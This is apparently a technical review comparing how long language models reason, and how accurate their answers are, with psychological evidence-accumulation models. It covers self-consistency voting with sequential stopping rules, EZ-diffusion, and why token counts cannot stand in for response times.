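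Another of their tasks asked a trivial question, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, surrounded by irrelevant mathematics. With five such distractions, R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest, but it did not fall this way when R1 was asked to reason more. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%, both on its longer attempts and when it was asked to reason more. The longer reasoning itself probably harmed that model's accuracy, because it gave the distractions more chances to affect the answer.

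Newer models also show both gains and losses. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) found that turning on thinking mode raised Grok's accuracy on eye charts from 64.1% to 96.6% and its median time from 8 to 85 seconds. GPT's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.3%, while its median time rose from 70 to 104 seconds. *LSR-Ben* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on finding mistakes in worked reasoning. More thinking generally helped, but less so on analogies. A thinking mode may change more than the length of the reasoning, so these results are weaker evidence about length than results from reasoning traces stopped early.

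### Reasoning past the answer

Researchers can also make a model continue reasoning after it would normally stop. In one test in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, prompts to wait and think more raised accuracy from 82.2% to 87.3% as average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens. At 15,980 tokens, accuracy fell to 70.3%. Extra reasoning seems to start hurting accuracy later on harder problems. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) puts this point at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones.

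Accuracy cannot rise to 87.3% and then fall to 70.3% in a simple accumulator where every problem starts evenly balanced between right and wrong and has a constant drift rate. Extra time would lower accuracy only on problems whose drift is towards a wrong answer. Accuracy on these problems is never above 50%, so a total fall of 17 points would require them to make up at least 34% of the set. Overall accuracy could then never have exceeded 83%, which is the other 66% plus half of the 34%. Either the later text undid correct answers, or the language model leaned towards the right answer on some of these problems before it began reasoning.

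Zhai and colleagues measured how much of a successful trace comes after the model could have answered correctly. They found the earliest step at which the model gave the right answer when forced to respond, and counted everything later as redundant. Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across combinations of model and problem set. In six of the eight combinations, the typical trace needed only its first step. The shortest version they tested contained one step, so some of these problems may have needed no reasoning. A forced answer can also be right at one step and wrong at the next, in which case some of the later text was still useful.

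They attribute this to training that rewards correct answers without penalizing length. In their theory, a problem requires K advances, each attempt at an advance succeeds with probability p, and the reward depends only on making all K. They prove that no stopping rule with a finite average length is optimal, because another attempt can only improve the chance of success.

The result seems to hold only for a model that cannot tell whether it has finished. A model that knew when it had made its last advance could stop there, after K/p attempts on average, and always earn the reward. The theory also assumes that further reasoning never does harm, but Jayabahu and Adeleke found that it often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

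### People and models on the same problem

In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) asked whether people's and models' longest attempts tend to be successes or failures. Wang reanalysed the data from de Varda and colleagues' cost-of-thinking study, using six open reasoning models and three tasks: ARC's visual puzzles, intuitive judgements about short stories, and relational reasoning. Wang left out arithmetic because the models made no mistakes on it.

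On the visual puzzles, the models did write more on the puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. To compare attempts at the same puzzle, Wang fitted

log t = βc + β′cM + solver effect + problem effect

where t is response time or reasoning length, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and M is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The problem effect removes the tendency of some problems to take everyone longer. A positive β means that people's correct attempts are longer than their wrong ones, and β′ is the difference between models and people. The table also gives the results of fitting people and models separately.

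| Task | People alone | Models alone | Difference in the joint fit (β′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | +0.24 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| Intuitive reasoning | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Relational reasoning | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

On the visual puzzles, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failures on the same puzzle, while the models' failed attempts were about 31% longer than their successes. The difference was −0.66 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50). The pattern was similar for intuitive reasoning, although the human effect there could be due to chance.

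Relational reasoning is the exception. When Wang fitted the language models' data without the human data, the models' successful attempts were also the longer ones. The joint fit reversed this because it estimates how long each problem usually takes mostly from the much larger human sample. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, so neither estimate for the models deserves much weight.

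The main limitation is that each model attempted each problem only once, so the comparison on a given puzzle is between different models. If a puzzle is hard for R1 and easy for GPT-OSS, R1 may write an unusually long trace and fail while GPT-OSS writes a short one and succeeds. The formula would then show longer traces for failures even if length and success were unrelated across repeated attempts by either model. The samples from Su and Yi avoid this problem, but they come from small models and cover only mathematics.

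The human result also has more than one cause. Some people gave up early, and among wrong attempts at the visual puzzles, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Drawing a complete solution also takes time, which a sequential sampling model would count partly as non-decision time. When Wang controlled for the number of edits, the human effect fell from 0.24 to 0.13. People's errors tend to be slow in careful perceptual decisions, so the fast failures here may occur because people can abandon the task.

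### Whether slow errors count against accumulation

The models' long failed attempts do not rule out evidence accumulation, because sequential sampling models also produce slow errors when the drift rate varies or the threshold falls with time. Differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain the long failures in Su's rankings, where every rank contains the same problems. The drift rate would have to vary between attempts at the same problem, or the threshold would have to fall during an attempt. Variation between attempts is plausible, because one run may start with a good method and another with a poor one.

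Confidence at the end of the trace could help separate these explanations. If a model stopped at a fixed level of confidence, it would be equally confident after long and short traces. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, had models state their confidence on two sets of science questions and found that both confidence and accuracy were lower after longer reasoning, most clearly in R1. This is evidence against models stopping at a fixed level of confidence, although the percentage a model states may not match whatever controls stopping.

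The result is compatible with a falling threshold, but also with a fixed threshold on evidence and a varying drift rate, which likewise makes slow answers less certain. Researchers could distinguish the two by measuring support for the chosen answer just before the end of each of many attempts at one problem. Support should be lower in longer attempts if the threshold falls, and the same in all attempts if it is fixed.

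In the diffusion model, a lower threshold makes errors faster, because a poor starting point then matters more. If low effort acts like a lower threshold, wrong attempts at low effort should be relatively short, and may even be shorter than right ones. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found a negative correlation between length and accuracy in all but three cases, all from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. Repeating Su's experiment at several effort settings would be a much better test, especially as the low accuracy of some of the shortest attempts already looks like a fast-error effect.

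### Failed attempts that keep searching

Another, simpler explanation for long failures is that a model keeps trying when it hasn't found an answer. Suppose each try takes 500 tokens and has a 30% chance of finding the right answer, and the model stops after ten tries. Successful responses would average about 1,500 tokens and failed ones would take 5,000, even though no evidence builds up towards a threshold.

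The text of failed traces gives this explanation some support. Wang compared traces of equal length and found more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", in failed attempts at the visual puzzles. In relational reasoning, failed traces contained more repeated phrases. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) mapped how the claims in a trace depend on one another. In the Tents puzzle, failed traces had larger, more diffuse networks of claims, and their first error came earlier.

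Models give many wrong answers confidently, whereas a model that had merely run out of useful reasoning steps should be unsure. Carlon and colleagues found that 21% to 36% of completed low- and medium-effort traces from GPT-OSS left the correct option with a probability below 1 in 10,000. This looks more like a process that has reached the threshold for a wrong answer, although the probability could be that low simply because the trace already contained its answer.

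They also took Qwen traces that were heading for a wrong answer and let them continue. Between 27% and 38% ended with the right answer, compared with 20% to 30% when the model had to answer immediately. Between 36% and 56% kept the original wrong answer. More searching therefore corrected a few attempts. I expect long failures to be a mixture of continued searching and commitment to a wrong answer, so their average length cannot identify either process.

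Forcing an answer at regular intervals could separate two kinds of failed attempt. If the model is still searching, its forced answers should keep changing or have little support. If it is accumulating evidence for a wrong answer, support for that answer should grow. In a third kind of failure, the model finds the right answer and then switches to a wrong one. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) detects this kind by forcing an answer every 512 tokens and picking out traces where the answer was right at some point in the first 2,048 tokens but wrong at the end.

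Wang proposes assigning random token limits to repeated attempts by the same model at the same problem. If accuracy keeps rising with the limit, long failures may be worth accepting for the successes that long reasoning brings. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the extra text achieves little. Carlon and colleagues' experiment with stopped traces is close to this design, and in it Qwen3-14B's accuracy still rose by almost 6 points between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens.

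## Sampling several answers until they agree

Software can run a language model many times on the same question, count the final answers, and stop when one is far enough ahead. This algorithm explicitly implements accumulation to a threshold. It is uncertain whether anything accumulates towards a threshold while the model writes a single reasoning trace.

### A fixed number of votes

The simplest way to combine several traces is self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. The software samples many traces for one question, ignores the reasoning, and returns the most frequent final answer. If ten traces end in 12, 15, 12, 12, 9, 12, 15, 12, 12 and 7, it returns 12. The method works when correct reasoning repeatedly leads to the same answer while mistakes lead to many different ones.

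Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025) note in *CONSOL* that studies typically use 40 or 64 samples per question, which multiplies the computation needed. Much of that computation is wasted on easy questions, where the first few answers already agree.

Software can safely stop sampling once the remaining votes cannot change the winner. With a budget of 16 samples, for example, an answer with nine votes has already won. Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, found that this rule saved 28–30% of the samples at that budget. To save more, the software has to stop while later votes could still change the result.

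### A threshold on the lead

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the test assumes that the model gives one of them 60% of the time and the other 40%. The test has to find out which is which. This is the random walk from the dot-motion example, with votes instead of glimpses:

1. Each vote for A adds log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 to the logarithm of the odds that A is the more frequent answer, and each vote for B subtracts 0.405.
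2. A certainty of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and log 19 = 2.944.
3. Since 2.944/0.405 = 7.3, the software stops when one answer is 8 votes ahead.

*Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) gives the general rule for when to stop sampling. The required lead is log((1 − δ)/δ) / log(p/(1 − p)), rounded up, where p is the assumed share of the more frequent answer and δ is the tolerated error.

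The true split may differ from the assumed one. If p now stands for the true share and k for the required lead, two formulas in Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, give the test's performance:

probability of picking the more frequent answer: P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

mean number of samples = k(2P − 1) / (2p − 1)

| True split | Test picks the more frequent answer | Mean number of samples |
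|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | (tie) | 64 |
| 55/45 | 83% | 53 |
| 60/40 | 96% | 37 |
| 80/20 | over 99.9% | 13 |
| 90/10 | over 99.9% | 10 |

At a 60/40 split, a fixed vote of 40 samples would pick the more frequent answer only about 90% of the time, and it would take about 75 samples to match the sequential test's 96%. Wald's optimality result explains this difference. But the sequential test's 95% accuracy is guaranteed only if the true split is at least as uneven as the assumed one. If the true split is 55/45, the same rule picks the less frequent answer one time in six.

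Meyerson and colleagues used this kind of rule to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose one move at a time from the current position, and the software accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of every other. The final solution had no errors. If each vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and errors are independent, a three-vote lead is wrong about once in a billion times. At the same error rate, using a single vote for each move would have produced about a thousand errors. A race rule, in which the first move to collect three votes wins, would also have solved the puzzle. Most moves were settled within the first few votes, but one took 18 rounds.

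### When the most frequent answer is wrong

Meyerson and colleagues state that their method requires the correct move to be at least as likely as any incorrect one. Suppose instead that the model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. By the same arithmetic, a test that requires a lead of 8 is right only 4% of the time, compared with 40% for a single sample, and it takes 37 samples on average. As with a negative drift rate in the diffusion model, a higher threshold would reduce accuracy further.

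The test finds the model's most frequent answer, which may be wrong. For three models on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Huang, Ma and Zhou report that the most frequent answer was correct on 87.6% of questions, while the correct answer was among the two most frequent on 93.3%. The gap can be much wider on harder problems. Li and Li examined up to 1,024 samples per problem from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on competition mathematics. As the number of samples increased from 16 to 1,024, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 80.0% to 95.2%, but the accuracy of the vote stayed near 60%.

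*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains how more sampling can even lower overall accuracy. Suppose a model's answers split 90/10 in favour of the right answer on 60% of questions, and 55/45 in favour of the wrong answer on the rest. A single sample is right 72% of the time on average, but the accuracy of a majority vote falls towards 60% as the number of independent samples grows, because the vote increasingly settles on the wrong answer to the second group of questions.

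| Required lead | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (a single sample) | 72% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 74% |
| 8 | 67% |

Requiring a small lead removes the occasional mistakes on the first group. Requiring a larger one corrects little more there but removes the lucky right answers on the second group, so accuracy falls towards 60%. A higher threshold can therefore reduce accuracy even when the stopping rule is good.

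With more than two possible answers, a vote's accuracy also depends on how the errors are spread. Li and Li consider a model that is right 30% of the time, wrong 60% of the time and gives no usable answer 10% of the time. A vote of 16 samples is right 7.4% of the time if all the wrong responses give the same answer, and 88.7% of the time if they are spread evenly over 32 wrong answers.

### Adapting the test to many answers

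Most questions have more than two possible answers, and the designer rarely knows how the model's answers will split. ConSol, the method of Lee and colleagues, handles the extra answers by testing only the two most frequent so far. It compares the hypothesis that these two are equally common with the hypothesis that the leader has 50.01% of their combined votes. With the paper's settings, each vote for the leader multiplies the evidence by 1.0002 and the test stops at about 1.0005, so it stops when the leader is three votes ahead.

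ConSol used 64–89% fewer tokens than drawing 40 samples per question. Its accuracy was the same or higher in three of the five comparisons and fell by 0.7 and 1.5 points in the other two. The gains included a rise from 70% to 80% with o3-mini at low effort on a mathematics competition. But the nominal error rate of 5% is misleading. Two equally common answers would produce a three-vote lead after nine votes on average, and at a 60/40 split this lead identifies the more frequent answer only 77% of the time. ConSol does well because o3-mini usually gives one answer more than half the time, so a low threshold is enough. When the answers are scattered, the test can run much longer. On one geometry problem, a variant of ConSol took 63 samples and collected about 20 different answers before the correct one led by 9 votes to 6.

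An older method, adaptive consistency, computes the probability that the leading answer is really more common than the runner-up and stops sampling when that probability reaches, for example, 95%. It starts with no assumption about how uneven the split between answers will be. Huang, Ma and Zhou improve on this by estimating the typical split from the model's record on similar questions. The estimate might be 50% for the top answer, 20% for the next and the rest scattered, without specifying which answer will be on top.

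An exact calculation would have to consider every way of matching the observed answers to these shares, which quickly becomes impractical. Huang, Ma and Zhou instead count the two most frequent answers separately and pool all the others. They prove that when the shares are known, this loses nothing as the required certainty approaches 100%. The expected number of samples is then close to

log(1/δ) / ((p₁ − p₂) · log(p₁/p₂))

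where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two most frequent answers. The denominator is the average evidence from one sample, so it plays the part of the drift rate.

In a simulation with known answer shares and a target of 95%, the new method used an average of 12.4 samples and adaptive consistency used 24.6. Much of this difference arose because adaptive consistency exceeded the target by more, finding the most frequent answer 99.5% of the time against 96.4% for the new method. With a target of 99%, the new method found that answer 99.2% of the time using 18.1 samples, about a quarter fewer than adaptive consistency needed for similar reliability. On CommonsenseQA, with the shares learned from other questions, the new method used 9.1 samples for Llama-3.1-405B and had an accuracy of 89.3%, while adaptive consistency used 12.0 and had an accuracy of 90.0%.

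### The price of a guarantee

Adaptive consistency has another weakness, which is that it checks the evidence after every sample. Each check is a new chance for a lucky run to look convincing, so the overall error rate can exceed the stated one. Anytime-valid tests are designed to remain reliable however often someone checks. One way to build them is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 coin and stakes a fraction λ of the total on every vote. After n₁ votes for the leading answer and n₂ for its rival, the gambler has

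(1 + λ)ⁿ¹ · (1 − λ)ⁿ²

If the leading answer is not really more common than its rival, the bets are fair at best, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 coins. Reaching 20 coins is therefore evidence, at the 5% level, that the leading answer really is more common.

This protection takes many samples when the split is close. At 60/40, even with the best choice of λ, the gambler needs about 150 samples to reach 20 coins, compared with 37 for the test that assumed a 60/40 split. That test only had to distinguish 60/40 from 40/60, while this one has to rule out a tie. At 80/20, the gambler needs only about 16 samples. The number also depends on the formula. The rule in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) cannot stop before 53 samples at the 5% level, even if every answer is the same, so it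 saves no samples when the budget is 20.

*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) extends the betting approach to questions with an unlimited number of possible answers. The method tests one answer, named in advance, against the strongest rival seen so far. It must also rule out a more common answer that has not yet appeared. For example, an answer that the model gives 30% of the time has less than a 3% chance of not appearing in ten samples. The guarantee concerns only which answer is most frequent, so Ota and colleagues describe it as "distinct from answer correctness".

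*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) comes closest to a race model. Each answer has its own accumulator, a running total that starts when the answer first appears, and the test checks whether any answer's share exceeds a set level. The test keeps all its evidence when the leading answer changes. Because a new accumulator can join at any time, it also solves a problem that race models have with open-ended questions. *BARS* (2026) adds the option of refusing to answer, which is sensible when no answer is clearly ahead.

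### Reading the probabilities behind each vote

Voting discards information about how close each decision was. At the end of one trace, a small Llama model gave options A to D the probabilities 0.26, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.10. Self-consistency would record only one letter, but Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, use all four probabilities. Their method tracks an imaginary gambler who wins or loses in proportion to the difference between two answers' probabilities. It stops sampling when the leading answer has beaten every other answer in a separate comparison. The method needs a fixed list of answers and access to the model's probabilities, so it suits multiple-choice questions on open models.

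On 90 multiple-choice questions, the method used 46–96% fewer traces than two tests that counted only answers. But Huang, Zhang and colleagues had flattened the probabilities to make the decisions closer, and the savings were largest where they flattened them most. With unaltered probabilities and at most 128 traces, the method identified the most frequent answer in 57% of runs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 38% for a version of CITE. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 91% and 89%. The gain disappears if every trace ends with nearly all the probability on one answer, because counting answers then gives the same information. Such traces are probably common with reasoning models, which often state the answer before the end of the trace.

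### Ensembles that exchange answers

DASE, the ensemble method in Medina (2026), *Adaptive Consensus in LLM Ensembles via Sequential Evidence Accumulation*, is modelled directly on evidence accumulation. Five model instances answer a question independently, and from the second round on they also see the previous round's answers. A marker starts at 0 and can move one step per round towards a wall at +W, which represents consensus, or one at −W, which represents its absence, depending on how well the answers agree. Since the walls don't represent particular answers, any number of answers is possible. If the marker reaches +W, the system returns the current most common answer. If it reaches −W, the system returns the most common answer from all rounds and flags the question for review.

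On 546 graduate-level science questions with W = 4, the system correctly answered 81.1% of the questions that reached the right wall and 41.5% of those that reached the left. On competition mathematics, with stronger models and W = 2, the figures were 98.3% and 72.8%. Which wall a question reaches is therefore a useful signal of the answer's reliability. With the original models, raising W from 4 to 8 improved accuracy on competition mathematics from 59.3% to 65.0% and increased the number of model calls from about 32 to 57. On the science questions, the same change increased calls from about 29 to 52 but left accuracy at 70.0%.

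Medina does not claim that the method is optimal, because the answers stop being independent after the first round. When one model adopts another's answer, agreement grows without new evidence. On the science questions, the methods that shared answers became less accurate beyond about 30 calls, while ordinary self-consistency kept improving up to 70. Medina noticed this pattern only after the experiment, so it needs a separate test.

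A sequential test can fail to stop early when its evidence is uninformative. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) had a judge model score the agreement among three models after each round of debate, and added up the evidence that the debate had usefully converged. On school mathematics, the test stopped after 1.01 rounds on average, with 97.0% accuracy against 99.0% for five fixed rounds. On MMLU, it ran to its limit of eight rounds on 99.5% of questions. The judge's score was about the same whether the agreed answer was right or wrong, so the drift rate was close to zero and the total almost never reached a threshold.

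### Why the accumulator account fits here

Independent sampling meets the main assumptions of a sequential sampling model almost by construction. For a fixed question and settings, each trace is a separate draw from the same distribution, whereas the sentences within a trace build on one another. The running total is a visible count, so researchers can read it without interrupting the model or training a probe. The designer also sets the threshold and starts every count at zero, which removes the shifted starting points that produce fast errors in people.

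As a result, the model can make predictions without being fitted to the outcome. If an engineer estimates that the sampled answers to a question split 60/40, the formulas predict that halving the required lead from 8 to 4 will cut the average number of samples from 37 to 13 and the probability of picking the more frequent answer from 96% to 84%. As in the diffusion model, mixing easy and hard questions makes wrong results slower on average than right ones. If half the questions split 80/20 and half 60/40, always in favour of the right answer, a lead of 8 takes about 25 samples on average when the result is right and 37 when it is wrong. These predictions are not evidence that a single reasoning trace works the same way, because the threshold is in the software around the language model.

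### Errors that all samples share

Repeated samples provide evidence about what the model tends to answer, whereas new dots provide evidence about the true direction of motion. If the model usually misunderstands a question in the same way, each new sample is likely to repeat the mistake.

This can happen even when the samples are independent. Bay and Yearick distinguish dependence between attempts at one problem, which they found to be near zero, from differences in difficulty between problems. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half the problems and 40% on the other half. Over the whole set, the correctness of two attempts at the same problem has a correlation of 0.17, although neither attempt influences the other. More samples give a more precise estimate of the model's tendency on each problem, but cannot change it.

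Voting sometimes works better when the question's form changes between samples. In a word-sorting task, Li and Li gave Qwen3.5-4B the words in a different order for each sample. Single answers were about as accurate as before, but the accuracy of the vote rose by 21.1 percentage points because the model repeated the same wrong answer less often.

### A trace as the unit of time

The test counts samples, but each sample is a whole trace of variable length. If an easy question needs 13 samples of 1,000 tokens each and a hard one needs 37 samples of 4,000 tokens each, the hard question takes about three times as many samples but 11 times as many tokens. If the traces run in parallel, the waiting time depends on the slowest traces instead.

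Parallel traces also finish at different times, so software that counts votes as they arrive counts the short traces first. Because longer attempts at a question are more often wrong, the early votes are not a random sample, and their split may differ from the final one.

In *MARS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) run 512 reasoning traces in parallel and force an answer from each unfinished one every 2,048 tokens, which avoids waiting for whole traces. These provisional answers can change. On one competition problem, 89% of the traces at first gave the same wrong answer, and the correct one overtook it later. A rival method that stopped when the provisional majority looked stable cut a small DeepSeek model's accuracy on one competition from 70% to 35%.

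MARS instead estimates how many traces are likely to switch. If the leader has 300 votes, its nearest rival has 150, and only 20 traces are unfinished, the lead is safe, because each switch from the leader to the rival narrows it by two votes and 20 switches would narrow it by only 40. With 400 unfinished traces, the same lead could disappear. The required lead therefore depends on how many traces might still change their answers, so a fixed vote threshold could not replace this rule. On three mathematics competitions, MARS used 25–47% fewer tokens than full self-consistency, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 percentage points.

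## What cannot be estimated without a true response time

When software samples answers until one is far enough ahead, its designer chooses the threshold and so knows its value. Psychologists have to infer a person's threshold from behaviour, which they can do because they measure response times as well as accuracy, and because a second is the same length for everyone. A token is not a standard unit like a second, so some of the conclusions that psychologists draw about people cannot be drawn about language models.

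### What response times add to accuracy

Suppose two people are both right 88% of the time. In the diffusion model, one could have a drift rate of 0.5 and a threshold of 2, and the other a drift rate of 1 and a threshold of 1. Accuracy depends only on the product of drift rate and threshold, which is 1 in both cases, so we couldn't distinguish these people by accuracy alone, however many trials they completed. But their mean decision times would be 3.05 and 0.76, respectively. The slower person is less able but more careful. With a threshold of 2, the faster person would be right 98% of the time.

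Echenique and colleagues get the missing information from the average score divided by the mean decision time, where a correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1. This ratio equals v/a, the drift rate divided by the threshold. It is 0.25 for the slower person and 1 for the faster one. Since the product va is 1 for both, the ratio determines each person's drift rate and threshold.

Without response times, the diffusion model reduces to the logit model, which economists commonly use to predict choices. When Echenique and colleagues analysed people's choices between payments at different dates, adding response times improved the predictions and raised the estimates of participants' patience.

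### EZ-diffusion

Measured response times also include non-decision time, so researchers need a third measurement. The full diffusion model, which Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, review, draws on whole distributions of response times. EZ-diffusion, which Wagenmakers, van der Maas and Grasman introduced in 2007, needs only the proportion of correct answers P and the mean M and variance V of the correct response times. With thresholds at +a and −a and s = 1, the equations for P above ½ are

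L = log(P / (1 − P))

v = [L · (P − ½ − L · P(1 − P)) / V]^¼

a = L / (2v)

non-decision time = M − (a/v)(2P − 1)

Accuracy gives the product of v and a. The variance then gives the drift rate v, because at a fixed accuracy a lower v spreads the decision times more widely. For the two people above, the variances are 5.47 and 0.34. The mean is used only in the last equation, which subtracts the mean decision time and treats whatever remains as non-decision time.

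In *Notes on Drift Diffusion Models*, Long applied the method to a participant who judged under time pressure whether strings of letters were words, and was right on 864 of 960 trials. With s = 1, the estimates are a drift rate of 2.05, a threshold of 0.54 and a non-decision time of 0.33 seconds. The decision took about 0.21 seconds on average, less time than the participant spent reading and pressing the key.

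EZ-diffusion calculates three parameters from three summary statistics, so it usually returns estimates even when no diffusion process produced the data. Long notes that matching the statistics perfectly does not guarantee a match to the full distribution. The method also assumes that right and wrong answers take equally long, which is often untrue when a language model attempts the same problem repeatedly.

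### Replacing seconds with tokens

*The EZ-Diffusion Model*, an online calculator for the method, requires times in seconds. Multiplying every time by a constant c divides the estimated drift rate by √c and multiplies the threshold by √c, so entering milliseconds would make the drift rate about 32 times too low and the threshold about 32 times too high. This mistake is easy to correct because there are 1,000 milliseconds in a second, but estimates from token counts cannot be corrected in the same way, because nobody knows how many tokens a language model writes per unit of decision time.

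Suppose two models both have a drift rate of 1 and a threshold of 1, but one writes 1,000 tokens per unit of decision time and the other 4,000. Their traces average 762 and 3,046 tokens. A researcher who assumed 1,000 tokens per unit for both would estimate a drift rate of 0.5 and a threshold of 2 for the wordier model, the same values as those of the weaker, more careful person. More data would not reveal the mistake, because both explanations predict the same accuracy and the same distribution of lengths. The researcher could define ability as evidence per token, but would then be counting wordiness as a lack of ability.

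The variance causes a separate problem because it depends on the sampling temperature. At 88% accuracy, the standard deviation of decision times in the basic diffusion model is 77% of their mean. If the standard deviation of total length is only 20% of the mean, the EZ-diffusion estimate of decision time is about a quarter of the trace, and the rest is counted as non-decision time. The table applies this calculation to the spreads from the commonsense-puzzle study discussed earlier, assuming 88% accuracy and log-normally distributed lengths.

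| Model | Estimated decision share at the recommended temperature | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37% | 115% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 57% | 474% |

If decision time's estimated share of the total is above 100%, non-decision time would have to be negative, which is impossible. Changing the assumed accuracy would not fix this, because the standard deviation of decision time in the basic model never exceeds about 82% of its mean. A language model can therefore look compatible with a diffusion process at one temperature and incompatible at another.

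Token limits distort the estimates too. Suppose the true drift rate is 0.5, the threshold is 2 and there is no non-decision time, and researchers discard every decision that takes longer than 6 units. They lose 10% of the decisions, and accuracy stays at 88%, but the variance of the decision times falls from 5.47 to 1.91. EZ-diffusion would then give a drift rate of 0.65, a threshold of 1.54 and a non-decision time of 0.64. Comparisons between models are still unfair when every model has the same limit, because the limit removes more traces from models that write more.

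### The text after the commitment point

Suppose a 1,000-token trace reaches its commitment point after 20% of its length, and a 2,000-token trace after 60%. The model took 200 tokens to decide in the first case and 1,200 in the second, so the second decision was six times as long, although the trace was only twice as long.

Both traces in this example continue for 800 tokens after the commitment point. EZ-diffusion can handle a constant tail like this by treating it as non-decision time, but its estimates are wrong when the tail varies. The next table shows these errors for a true drift rate of 1, a true threshold of 1 and a mean decision time of 0.76.

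| Tail after the decision | Estimated drift rate | Estimated threshold | Estimated non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always 2 units | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Mean of 2, standard deviation of 1, unrelated to the decision | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| Always twice as long as the decision | 0.58 | 1.73 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the model appears weaker and more cautious than it is. The final row is especially misleading because the estimated non-decision time is zero even though two-thirds of the trace comes after the decision.

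In real traces, the tail, meaning the steps after the model could first give the right answer, varies in length. Zhai and colleagues found that on the easiest competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps before it could answer correctly when forced to answer, and the tail made up 71.5% of the trace. On the hardest problems, it needed 19.0 steps, and the tail made up 58.9%. If these averages describe a typical trace, the tail grew from about 4 steps to about 27. The tail also varies between correct attempts at the same problem, where its share of R1's trace had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

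Subtracting the tail would help, but its length depends on how researchers measure it. Zhai and colleagues repeated their test by having GPT-4o-mini, a model without a reasoning trace, try to answer from the partial traces. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking on competition problems, the unnecessary share fell from 91% to 31%, so the part that appears necessary is 9% or 69% of the trace, depending on which model reads it. For R1, the unnecessary share fell only from 69% to 58%.

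The amount a model writes after its first candidate answer can also change when the problem stays the same. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put long extracts from Shakespeare's plays in front of mathematics problems. On olympiad problems, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning shrank from 28,771 to 16,415 tokens and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%, much as if it had lowered its threshold. But in Qwen3-32B's traces on easier problems, the part before the first candidate answer shrank by 12.4% and the part after it by 36.1%. Total length alone cannot show whether a model answered on weaker evidence or only dropped some routine checks.

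### Which conclusions survive

| Conclusion | Can token counts support it? |
|---|---|
| One model is more able, rather than more careful | No. Wordiness and checking affect the estimates of both drift rate and threshold |
| One model has a higher threshold than another | No. Tokens per unit of evidence differ between models by an unknown amount |
| A short trace means a confident answer | Not in general. A short trace may reflect a terse style or a habit of checking little |
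| One kind of problem gets longer traces than another from the same model | Yes, if the temperature, token limit, effort setting and prompt stay the same |
| A change of setting makes the same model's traces longer and more accurate | Yes, but the result does not show that the threshold rose |

Without a true response time, token counts can still support conclusions about order, but not about amount. If a model writes more about problem A than problem B under fixed settings, converting tokens to another unit cannot reverse that order. But the ratio between the two lengths may be far from the ratio between the decision times, as the 200-token and 1,200-token decisions show. The order also applies only to total length, since a longer trace could contain a shorter decision and a longer tail.

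### Latency-Response Theory

Testing specialists often analyse accuracy and response time together without a theory of how people reach their answers. Xu and colleagues adapted this approach to language models in Latency-Response Theory. For model i and question j, with some of the paper's symbols changed to avoid confusion with the threshold a, the equations are

probability of a correct answer = Φ(αⱼθᵢ + βⱼ)

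log Tᵢⱼ = ωⱼ − γⱼτᵢ + noise

correlation between θ and τ across models = ρ

Here θ is the model's ability, T is its reasoning length, and τ is its "speed". The function Φ turns any number into a probability. A question with a high β is easy, and one with a high α separates strong models from weak ones sharply. ω is the typical log length for the question, and γ is how strongly length depends on speed. The noise is normally distributed, with a separate variance for each question. Across models, θ and τ both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

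A higher speed means shorter traces. If γ is 0.5, a model with a speed of 1 typically writes 61% as many tokens as a model with a speed of 0. The speed parameter therefore describes how short a model's traces are compared with those of other models. A high drift rate, a low threshold, a terse style and a short tail would all raise it.

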